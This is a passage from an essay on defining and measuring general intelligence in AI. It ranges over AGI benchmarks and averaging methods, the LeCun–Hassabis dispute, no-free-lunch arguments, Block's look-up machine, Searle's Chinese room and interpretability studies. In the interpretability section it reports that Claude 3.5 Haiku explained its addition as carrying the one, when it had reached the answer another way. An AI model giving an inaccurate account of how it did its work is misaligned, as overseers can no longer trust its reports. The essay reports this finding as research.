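An experiment would be better evidence than another correlation. A laboratory could train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, and test each copy on the skills it hadn't practised. If the general factor is deep, training in chess or chemistry would raise the other scores too, whereas if it is contingent, they would change little. The laboratory could also test the effect of shared text by training models of the same size on text about different subjects. Psychologists can't do this with people, and their closest equivalent is the experiment in which working-memory training raised g in mice. Han and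 colleagues found that different kinds of reasoning depend on largely separate artificial neurons, which is some evidence against a single ability, although one training process might still improve all of these kinds together.

### Ten areas of human ability

A factor analysis of models can't detect an ability that they all lack. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Finding such gaps requires comparing models with people, which uses the earlier sense of general intelligence as breadth of ability.

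*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, describes tasks for each, and makes each area worth 10 points. A system that scored 100% would count as AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
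|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories, their weakest area. One task in this area is to summarise the ending of a novel that the user shared the day before. GPT-5's next weakest area was speed, followed by working memory, vision and retrieving what it had learned. It lost points on retrieval for making things up.

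The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still showed these two totals in August 2026, but they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback, a skill much like the one GPT-6 Astra has since used to learn unfamiliar games.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from research on how people differ, so it can miss abilities that nearly everyone has. For example, nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists when someone puts a box over it. Because adults barely differ in this, a factor analysis of their scores would not identify it as an ability, but a machine could lack it.

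It is also unclear how to score a model that keeps notes. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide a model's lack of memory and make its abilities look broader than they are. Krakauer, by contrast, compares testing a model without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Both positions are reasonable, because what a model can do with tools is a separate question from what it can do without them. Similarly, a man with amnesia who keeps a good diary may hold down a job even though he can't form new memories.

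### What an average hides

Adding up ten scores lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can score 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves also warn that a model with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

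Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

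Here are two imaginary models with three areas each.

| | Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uneven model | 90, 80, 10 | 60 | 42 | 24 | 42 |

The ordinary average doesn't distinguish the two models, but the uneven one scores much lower on Fourati's measure. On the ten areas, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24% by that measure.

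Those two numbers are less reliable than they look. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but it would be about 39% if the zero for memory storage were counted as 1%, even though a model that remembers 1% of what it should is hardly more capable than one that remembers nothing. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but this is weak support because percentages on two different scales have no particular reason to agree.

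A stricter average can also penalise models for failing problems that most people can't solve either. Fourati also applies the method to 17 published benchmarks, on which GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 57%) but a much lower harmonic mean (11% against 17%). About two-thirds of the difference between their harmonic means comes from one set of very hard mathematics contest problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. Most well-educated adults would score about zero on those problems, so by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard neither model's score shows a weakness.

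## Whether human intelligence is general, and how AI differs

Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as their standard of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, denies that any adult has general intelligence. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In this dispute, general intelligence means the ability to learn new tasks, and the two men disagree about how wide the range of tasks must be.

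The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general. LeCun's example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory. Hassabis answered that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both the brain and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after Turing's mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

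They disagreed less about existing AI. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), both said that LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it.

### Counting functions

LeCun made a more mathematical case in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain receives a string of a million bits, and recognising a pattern means computing a yes-or-no function of those bits. LeCun argues that the visual system can compute only a tiny fraction of all such functions.

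A string of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms. A function gives a yes or a no for each form, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions.

| Bits | Possible strings | Yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

For a million fibres the number is 2^(2^1,000,000). (In the interview LeCun said "two to the one million", which is the number of strings.)

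He is right that the brain can represent only a sliver of all possible functions. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, it has at most 2^(10¹⁵) possible states and can't represent more functions than that. There are already more functions than that on inputs of just 50 bits. But the same limit applies to any computer anyone could build, so it doesn't set people apart from machines.

Almost all of these functions also have no pattern. A function of 10 bits is a list of 1,024 answers. There are fewer than 2^1,014 descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description that short. The rest have no rule much shorter than the list, so the only way to learn one is to memorise it, and failing to do that hardly shows a lack of intelligence. Grammar, faces and shop prices do have patterns, so someone who has seen some cases can often predict others.

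LeCun replies that people may overlook patterns they aren't built to perceive. For example, they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the motion of each molecule, which may have a structure nobody notices. This is possible, but the evidence would have to be examples of such patterns, and the number of functions provides none.

LeCun's other example is better because it concerns an orderly task. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun thinks the child would never see as well as other children. Signals from neighbouring points in a scene would reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. The example is plausible and suggests that the visual cortex is specialised, but it doesn't settle whether the whole person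 is. An engineer who received the scrambled signal could probably work out the original order, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similarly bright.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch theorem, which LeCun's side relies on. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with an example in which someone predicts each morning, for three days, whether their oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. A person who always predicts "tasty" gets all three days right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three and none right in one, so on average they are right half the time. Someone who expects each day to be like the day before gets the same tally, as does someone who expects the opposite.

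The general theorem is that if every possible case counts equally, every learning method does only as well as guessing on examples it hasn't seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that counting every case equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under this assumption, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. In practice, some functions turn up far more often than others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which a method's performance depends on how well it matches the functions that turn up.

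The theorem does show that every learner must favour some patterns before it sees any data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that this preference can't originally come from experience with earlier tasks, because the theorem also applies to learning from those tasks. They illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed response to every situation. Each day the creatures face one situation, and those that respond wrongly die. If the responses were completely random at the start, the creatures still alive after three days will do no better than chance on the fourth, but they will do well if simple rules for responding were more common than others from the start and the world follows a simple rule.

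Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution began with such an advantage, because even simple molecular machinery computes simple functions more easily than complex ones. For learners in general, they propose a preference for short programs, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, except that a program's length depends on the information the learner already has.

So no learner can do better than guessing on average across all conceivable tasks, but one could still do well on most of the orderly tasks found in the world. The theorem also doesn't help compare a child with a chess program, since both have the same average across all tasks.

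### Whether people are bad at chess

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors expanded his argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, and the second is that people as a group can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what people do, which makes people general by definition.

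Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is as well adapted to chess as a person can be, yet it isn't very hard to write a program that easily beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

This confuses breadth with level. Carlsen isn't narrow just because he loses to a specialist at chess, since he can also learn to cook, drive and speak a foreign language. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better point when they write that people can't reach a high level at many tasks evolution didn't prepare them for, such as echolocation. But people can also do calculus and land airliners, which their ancestors didn't evolve to do, so the range of things people can learn is wide, even if they do so by combining older abilities and learning from one another. *The Relativity of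 AGI* (2026) also describes human competence as adaptation to a narrow range of "ecological and cultural" tasks. Including cultural tasks greatly weakens the claim that the range is narrow, because people have invented new ones much faster than evolution could adapt their brains to them.

Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with Hassabis, arguing that human intelligence is neither universal nor general. They write that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

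They are right that Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. With unlimited memory and data, a program that just stores answers can learn any function of 10 bits from 1,024 examples. A phone that runs a chess program can also run any other program that fits in its memory, but this doesn't make the chess program general. Their own standard is too hard, since no finite system can handle more than a tiny fraction of all functions. A useful standard has to be in between, such as how many kinds of orderly task a system can learn from a realistic amount of experience. A child does far better than a chess program by that standard.

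Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any human task and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Most people would call such a system extremely general, so much of this dispute is about what "general" means.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect, on engineering grounds, that specialised systems will outperform general ones because energy and computing power are limited. They cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also be the one that folds laundry. But they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common and hurt when they compete. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in a given case.

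They also call human intelligence a collection of specialised capabilities, which is close to the view that "intelligence" doesn't refer to a single property, even in people. The count of functions doesn't support that description, because it concerns tasks people can't do and doesn't show whether the tasks they can do depend on separate abilities.

By May 2026 Hassabis and LeCun disagreed even more about AI itself. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, while LeCun suggested that LLMs weren't intelligent at all, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games that September is a problem for LeCun's view, unless learning from text counts as prior training but what people learn growing up doesn't.

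### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel agree that people can achieve their goals in only a few of the possible environments, but they see no reason to give up the idea of general intelligence. In their February 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, and this report uses "general intelligence" in that sense from here on.

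Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the common picture of AI moving up a single line, from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. To place systems on such a line, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the scores. One formula might give a system 3.56, but they argue that there will always be another formula, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. It is also unclear which tasks belong on the list. Seeing a cluttered room correctly takes a great deal of processing, for example, but it may not belong on the same scale as solving word puzzles. Using human tasks as the standard doesn't avoid the problem, because it would be just as fair to use dolphin tasks, and people would then score lower for being unable to echolocate.

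They also appeal to the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different mental skills correlate poorly in people. That view is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because a correlation among people doesn't determine how much each skill should count when someone compares a person with a machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks or acts as people do, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. They expect AI to be stranger than either, combining superhuman and subhuman abilities and making surprising mistakes even in subjects where it excels. AI may therefore never go through a stage of being much like a person.

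If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image labeller gets it wrong, which critics have taken as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see.

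Likewise, one excellent score doesn't show that a machine with an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

Some comparisons are still possible. If one system is at least as good as another at every task on a list and better at some, it ranks higher however much each task counts. Many other rankings are nearly as secure. Suppose a chess program scores 100 at chess and 0 at everything else, while a child scores 5 at chess and averages 60 elsewhere. The child ranks higher unless chess makes up more than 39% of the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". Their argument is strongest for systems that are each much better than the other at many tasks.

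### The profile of models in late 2026

People and the best AI models are now such a pair. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins with two advances in research mathematics. In September 2026, AI contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Yet models sometimes fail at tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

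In November 2026, Google researchers published an exam of 544 questions, in 136 groups of four similar ones. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
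| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Much of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that is right 96.8% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would meet that requirement only 59% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 83.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on particular questions.

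These numbers don't show that people are more consistent. Human testers, working without tools, correctly answered 90.8% of the groups' original questions on a single try, and 12 of the 18 models had higher single-try scores. The selection of questions even favoured people, since Kelly and colleagues kept a group only if at least three of four testers had solved its original question and some earlier model had got it wrong. They didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly. If human errors were random, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time.

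People and AI models differ most clearly in which questions are hard for them. On the full set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the final questions, the 18 models ranged from 98% on mathematics and procedures down to 83% on vision. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order can be compared, and it is reversed. Across 19 narrower kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. This pattern is good evidence for strange intelligence, although the researchers had chosen the questions to expose models' weaknesses.

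More reasoning also helped with some tasks more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for consistent success rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

The exam results also support the warning about odd failures. In 61% to 85% of the groups where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one of the four questions and solved the other three on all six attempts. An observer who saw only the missed question and concluded that the model couldn't do that kind of task would usually have been wrong. But visual errors, mostly about the positions and numbers of objects, made up 73% of all wrong answers, and a pattern like that, unlike a single mistake, is evidence of a real weakness.

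Some models can be ranked without deciding how much each ability should count. GPT-6.2 Astra equalled or beat all the other models in each of the exam's four broad areas, so it comes first however much each area counts. GPT-6 Astra beat Gemini 4 Carbon in three areas but scored 92.5% to Gemini's 97.5% in mathematics and procedures, so their order depends on how much each area counts. People and the best models can't be ranked without making that decision, because people can manage everyday scenes and physical work that are hard for models, while few people could do research mathematics. This counts against the view that people and machines have one property in different amounts, but it is compatible with the view that they have it in different forms.

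Reliability matters more in long jobs than in exams. If a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues cite studies in which leading models often failed to complete multi-step office and research tasks, and in which consistency improved more slowly than accuracy. So a model that can do every step of a job may still be unable to do the whole job unless it detects and corrects its mistakes.

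## Whether it matters how the behaviour is produced

Exams, games and paid work all test what a system does. Several philosophers argue that such tests can't settle whether a system is intelligent, because it might produce the right behaviour in the wrong way. They mostly use "intelligent" in a minimal sense, for anything that thinks or reasons at all. General intelligence also requires the ability to handle a wide range of goals and environments, so a system could think or reason without being generally intelligent.

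### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can keep up an hour of typed conversation without working anything out. Programmers write a sensible reply to everything a person could type first, then to everything the person could type next, and so on until the replies cover an hour of conversation. Block suggests that they write what his Aunt Bertha would say, which gives the machine a consistent personality. The machine only has to find the conversation so far in its records and print the stored reply. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

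His target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His argument goes like this:

- If intelligence is just that capacity, anything with the capacity is intelligent.
- The machine has the capacity.
- The machine is not intelligent.
- Therefore intelligence is not just that capacity.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose each message has 100 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space. There are 27¹⁰⁰ such messages, or about 10¹⁴³. Most are gibberish, but people can type gibberish, so the machine needs a reply to each. After two messages from the person, there are about 10²⁸⁶ possibilities, which is more than the number of cubic Planck lengths in the observable universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, puts that number at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵. A Planck length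 is far smaller than any known particle. Block counts only meaningful sentences. He assumes there are 10¹⁵ to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

Block replies that his point is conceptual. It would be a mistake to define gold as yellow metal even if all the yellow metal in the universe happened to be gold, because we can conceive of yellow metal that isn't. In the same way, an imaginary machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. Another objection is that the machine works only for conversations up to some fixed length. Block answers that this is true of people too, since they die.

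This is a good defence if Turing was defining intelligence, but he may not have been. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only that a machine that does well in the imitation game does in fact think. A machine that can't fit in the universe is not a counterexample to that claim. So even if Block's argument is right, good conversation could still be strong evidence of intelligence in the world we live in.

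The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed repairing the definition by requiring the system to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the task gets longer. Block answered that this requirement concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

McDermott rejects the premise that the machine is unintelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by computing results in advance and storing them. If someone had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, they could in principle convert it automatically into a giant table. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with thoughts should also credit the table with them. He thinks people go wrong by picturing a clerk who looks things up and asking whether the clerk is clever, instead of considering the whole table.

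He is right that a dull final step doesn't make the whole system dull. But storing results can remove the work that made a system intelligent. A pupil who memorises a classmate's answers will do as well as the classmate on the same test without solving any of the problems. If filling in the table means running the Aunt Bertha program through every possible conversation, the thinking happens during those runs, and the table only records it.

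Others accuse Block of giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. People take Jones for a genius until they learn that he has been copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, and they don't need a new meaning of "intelligent" to change their minds about him.

### Maudlin's objection and its limits

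In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that AI already has general intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post about their article. He wrote that their starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, fails immediately because a large enough look-up table could do any task that involves typing. When another reader asked whether any performance could be good enough by itself, he said no.

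Maudlin also argued that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in an LLM than in a person. We infer that other people are intelligent partly because we know that they produce their behaviour in much the way we do, whereas we know that engineers built LLMs using human writing. Similarly, a shopper can tell at a glance that something is an apple, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper knows that people have been making convincing fakes.

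His point about evidence is sound, and it also applies to a chess program or a calculator. He goes too far when he adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, but the look-up table shows only that good answers don't guarantee intelligence.

Block imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He wrote that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument about the machine rules out at least one way of producing behaviour and leaves the others open. He thought the machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but admitted he couldn't say much more about it.

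An LLM is certainly not Block's machine. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds about 10¹¹ bits, far too few to store a separate reply to each of 10¹⁴³ messages, so it has to use the same parts for many different messages. That doesn't make it intelligent, however. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code. It looked for words such as "father" and answered with a stock question about them. It wasn't a table of conversations either, but Block considered it totally unintelligent.

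So an LLM could be using a large collection of shallow tricks, or something better. Knowing that it was trained to predict text doesn't settle which, because we can infer little from a training goal about how a model meets it, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) likewise object to ruling out AI cognition with overly simple arguments of this kind, but they also warn against ignoring how models differ from people.

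### What researchers find inside language models

Researchers can change what happens inside an LLM, which gives them a way to tell a look-up table from something more general. Altering one record in Block's machine would change only one reply, whereas altering a part that a model uses for many questions should change many answers in predictable ways.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for it out of 30 million components, used the stand-in to guess how the model reached an answer, and tested their guesses on the model itself. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model worked out the state and then the capital, rather than only recalling "Austin" from a similar sentence. The researchers found internal activity that stood for Texas,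 and when they replaced it with activity that stood for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the sum was near 92, separately worked out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5, and combined the two results to get 95. The part that handled 6 and 9 was a small look-up table, much like the one children memorise at school. The model used the same part to predict when an astronomical observation would end and in what year a journal had published its 36th volume. When the researchers swapped it for the part that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, which is how people explain addition but not how the model had done it.

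Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. For questions that went no more than a year ahead, it was right 82% of the time. The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. When the researchers took the internal activity from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they did the reverse, it tended to answer "14".

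The same 28 artificial neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, helped with sums, months, weekdays and hours. Some wrong answers came from errors late in the computation. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the tests but failed to convert it into the right month.

Beckmann and Queloz describe an older experiment that goes beyond arithmetic. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They left out every game that began with a certain opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still chose legal moves in those games. The researchers could also read from its internal activity which squares were empty and who held the others. Kenneth Li, one of the researchers, compares the model to a crow that listens to people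 calling out their moves and then calls out legal moves itself. Someone finds seeds on its perch laid out like the board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new position.

Being able to read something inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows this with a network that picks out one digit of a number. One way to get the hundreds digit of 4,725 is to divide by 100, round down to 47 and keep the 7. The paper reports that later parts of the network contained information resembling the result of the division, but that the network used a different route to form its answer. This is why the swaps in Claude and Llama are better evidence than finding "Texas" or "14" inside them.

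The evidence covers only some of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and chose their examples from those successes. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the same model contains memorised text, crude rules of thumb and general methods. So whether an answer comes from something like Block's machine has to be settled task by task. In the cases above it mostly doesn't, which is enough to show that training on text can produce general methods.

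### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980) made a more sweeping argument in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching and copying symbols, and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would find sensible. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

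Searle's argument, unlike Block's, applies to every program, however sophisticated. The rulebook could include a step for working out that Dallas is in Texas, and the man following it still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. So interpretability researchers can't answer Searle just by finding better methods inside a model.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man would then be running a second system that he has no access to. If someone asked him in English what the last Chinese question was about, he couldn't say, but if they asked in Chinese, they would get a good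 answer.

McDermott thinks that Searle makes the same mistake as people who picture a clerk inside Block's machine. Block holds that some systems run by a rule-following person would be intelligent, depending on whether their internal states affect one another as our mental states do. The systems reply shows a gap in Searle's argument. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, but nobody concludes from this that the speaker doesn't. However, the reply gives no positive reason to think that the room understands anything.

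Even if Searle is right about understanding, the room could still be intelligent in some sense. If its answers help people find their way, cure diseases and win at chess, it can use information to achieve many goals. Someone who denies that it is intelligent is also requiring that the symbols mean something to the system.

One proposed way to meet that condition is to connect the symbols to things in the world. Harnad (1991), in *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem*, suggests replacing Turing's typed conversation with a test of everything people can do, including picking out the objects they talk about. To pass, a robot would have to link words to objects, such as "apple" to apples. Harnad thinks Searle's argument does not apply to this test, although he accepts that no test of behaviour can guarantee a mind.

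### Whether intelligence needs a body

Chen and colleagues deny that a system needs a body to be intelligent. As Daily Nous quotes them, people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this made him no less intelligent. They also deny that a system needs to choose its own goals. They grant that current LLMs don't start things on their own, but say that an oracle that answers accurately but only when asked would still be intelligent.

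Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, objects that the alien and the brain in a vat show only that something can be intelligent without a body, while the article is about general intelligence. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. A body could matter because it lets a system act on its surroundings and learn from the results. He adds that Hawking is a poor stand-in for a brain in a vat because Hawking had a body and made his own decisions.

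Daniel Story, also commenting there, notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human cognitive tasks, yet call it "an anthropocentric bias" to count tasks that involve controlling a body.

Conner is right about the alien as Chen and colleagues describe it, since a radio conversation about the weather would show very little breadth. They could repair the example by supposing that the alien also discusses physics, invents games and gives good advice on raising children. Most people would then call its intelligence general. The oracle in Chen and colleagues' other example already answers "any question", so it has breadth of one kind. But neither example shows that a system can be general without choosing its own goals, which is the point Conner disputes.

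A system can be capable of achieving many goals without being able to choose them. An engineer who takes on whatever problems clients bring may have very broad abilities. But choosing a sensible goal when nobody has set one is also an ability, and a system that lacks it is less general than one that has it. A system without a body is also less general, because it can't fix a tap or calm a frightened horse, though it may still achieve a great many other goals. Learning from feedback doesn't always require a body either, since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games by making moves and seeing what happened.

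### Whether intelligence needs life

Some writers hold that only living things can be intelligent. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues roughly as follows:

- Intelligence serves an agent's own goals.
- Only something that must keep itself going has goals of its own, because only then does anything matter to it.
- Present machines don't have to keep themselves going.
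- Therefore any intelligence they show belongs to the people who made or use them.

A bacterium must find food and repair itself or die, whereas nothing is at stake for a chess program when it loses. Bruiger adds that an organism's cells also maintain themselves, so a robot that could only replace its own broken parts would still be unlike an animal. He thinks an artificial organism may be possible, but that people might be unable to control it.

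The second premise is plausible if having "own goals" means caring whether they are achieved, since a chess program doesn't care about winning. But the first premise is doubtful, because people often use their intelligence for goals that somebody else has set. A lawyer who finds a brilliant defence for a client she dislikes has shown her own intelligence, even though the goal was the client's.

The conclusion also treats all machines alike. Block answered a similar objection, that any machine's intelligence must belong to its programmers. He said that if engineers gave a machine ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. His look-up machine is different because a programmer thought of every joke it makes. Nobody at OpenAI had worked out the moves that GPT-6 Astra made in unfamiliar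 games.

Bruiger's definition of biological intelligence as the ability to survive is also too broad. He accepts that it makes every living thing intelligent. It gives no reason to call a child more intelligent than moss, since the moss may well live longer.

### Applying the same conditions to animals

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny, unconscious movements by his questioners, and could answer correctly only when the questioner knew the answer. Like Jones, Hans got his answers from someone else, but he was clever at reading people's movements.

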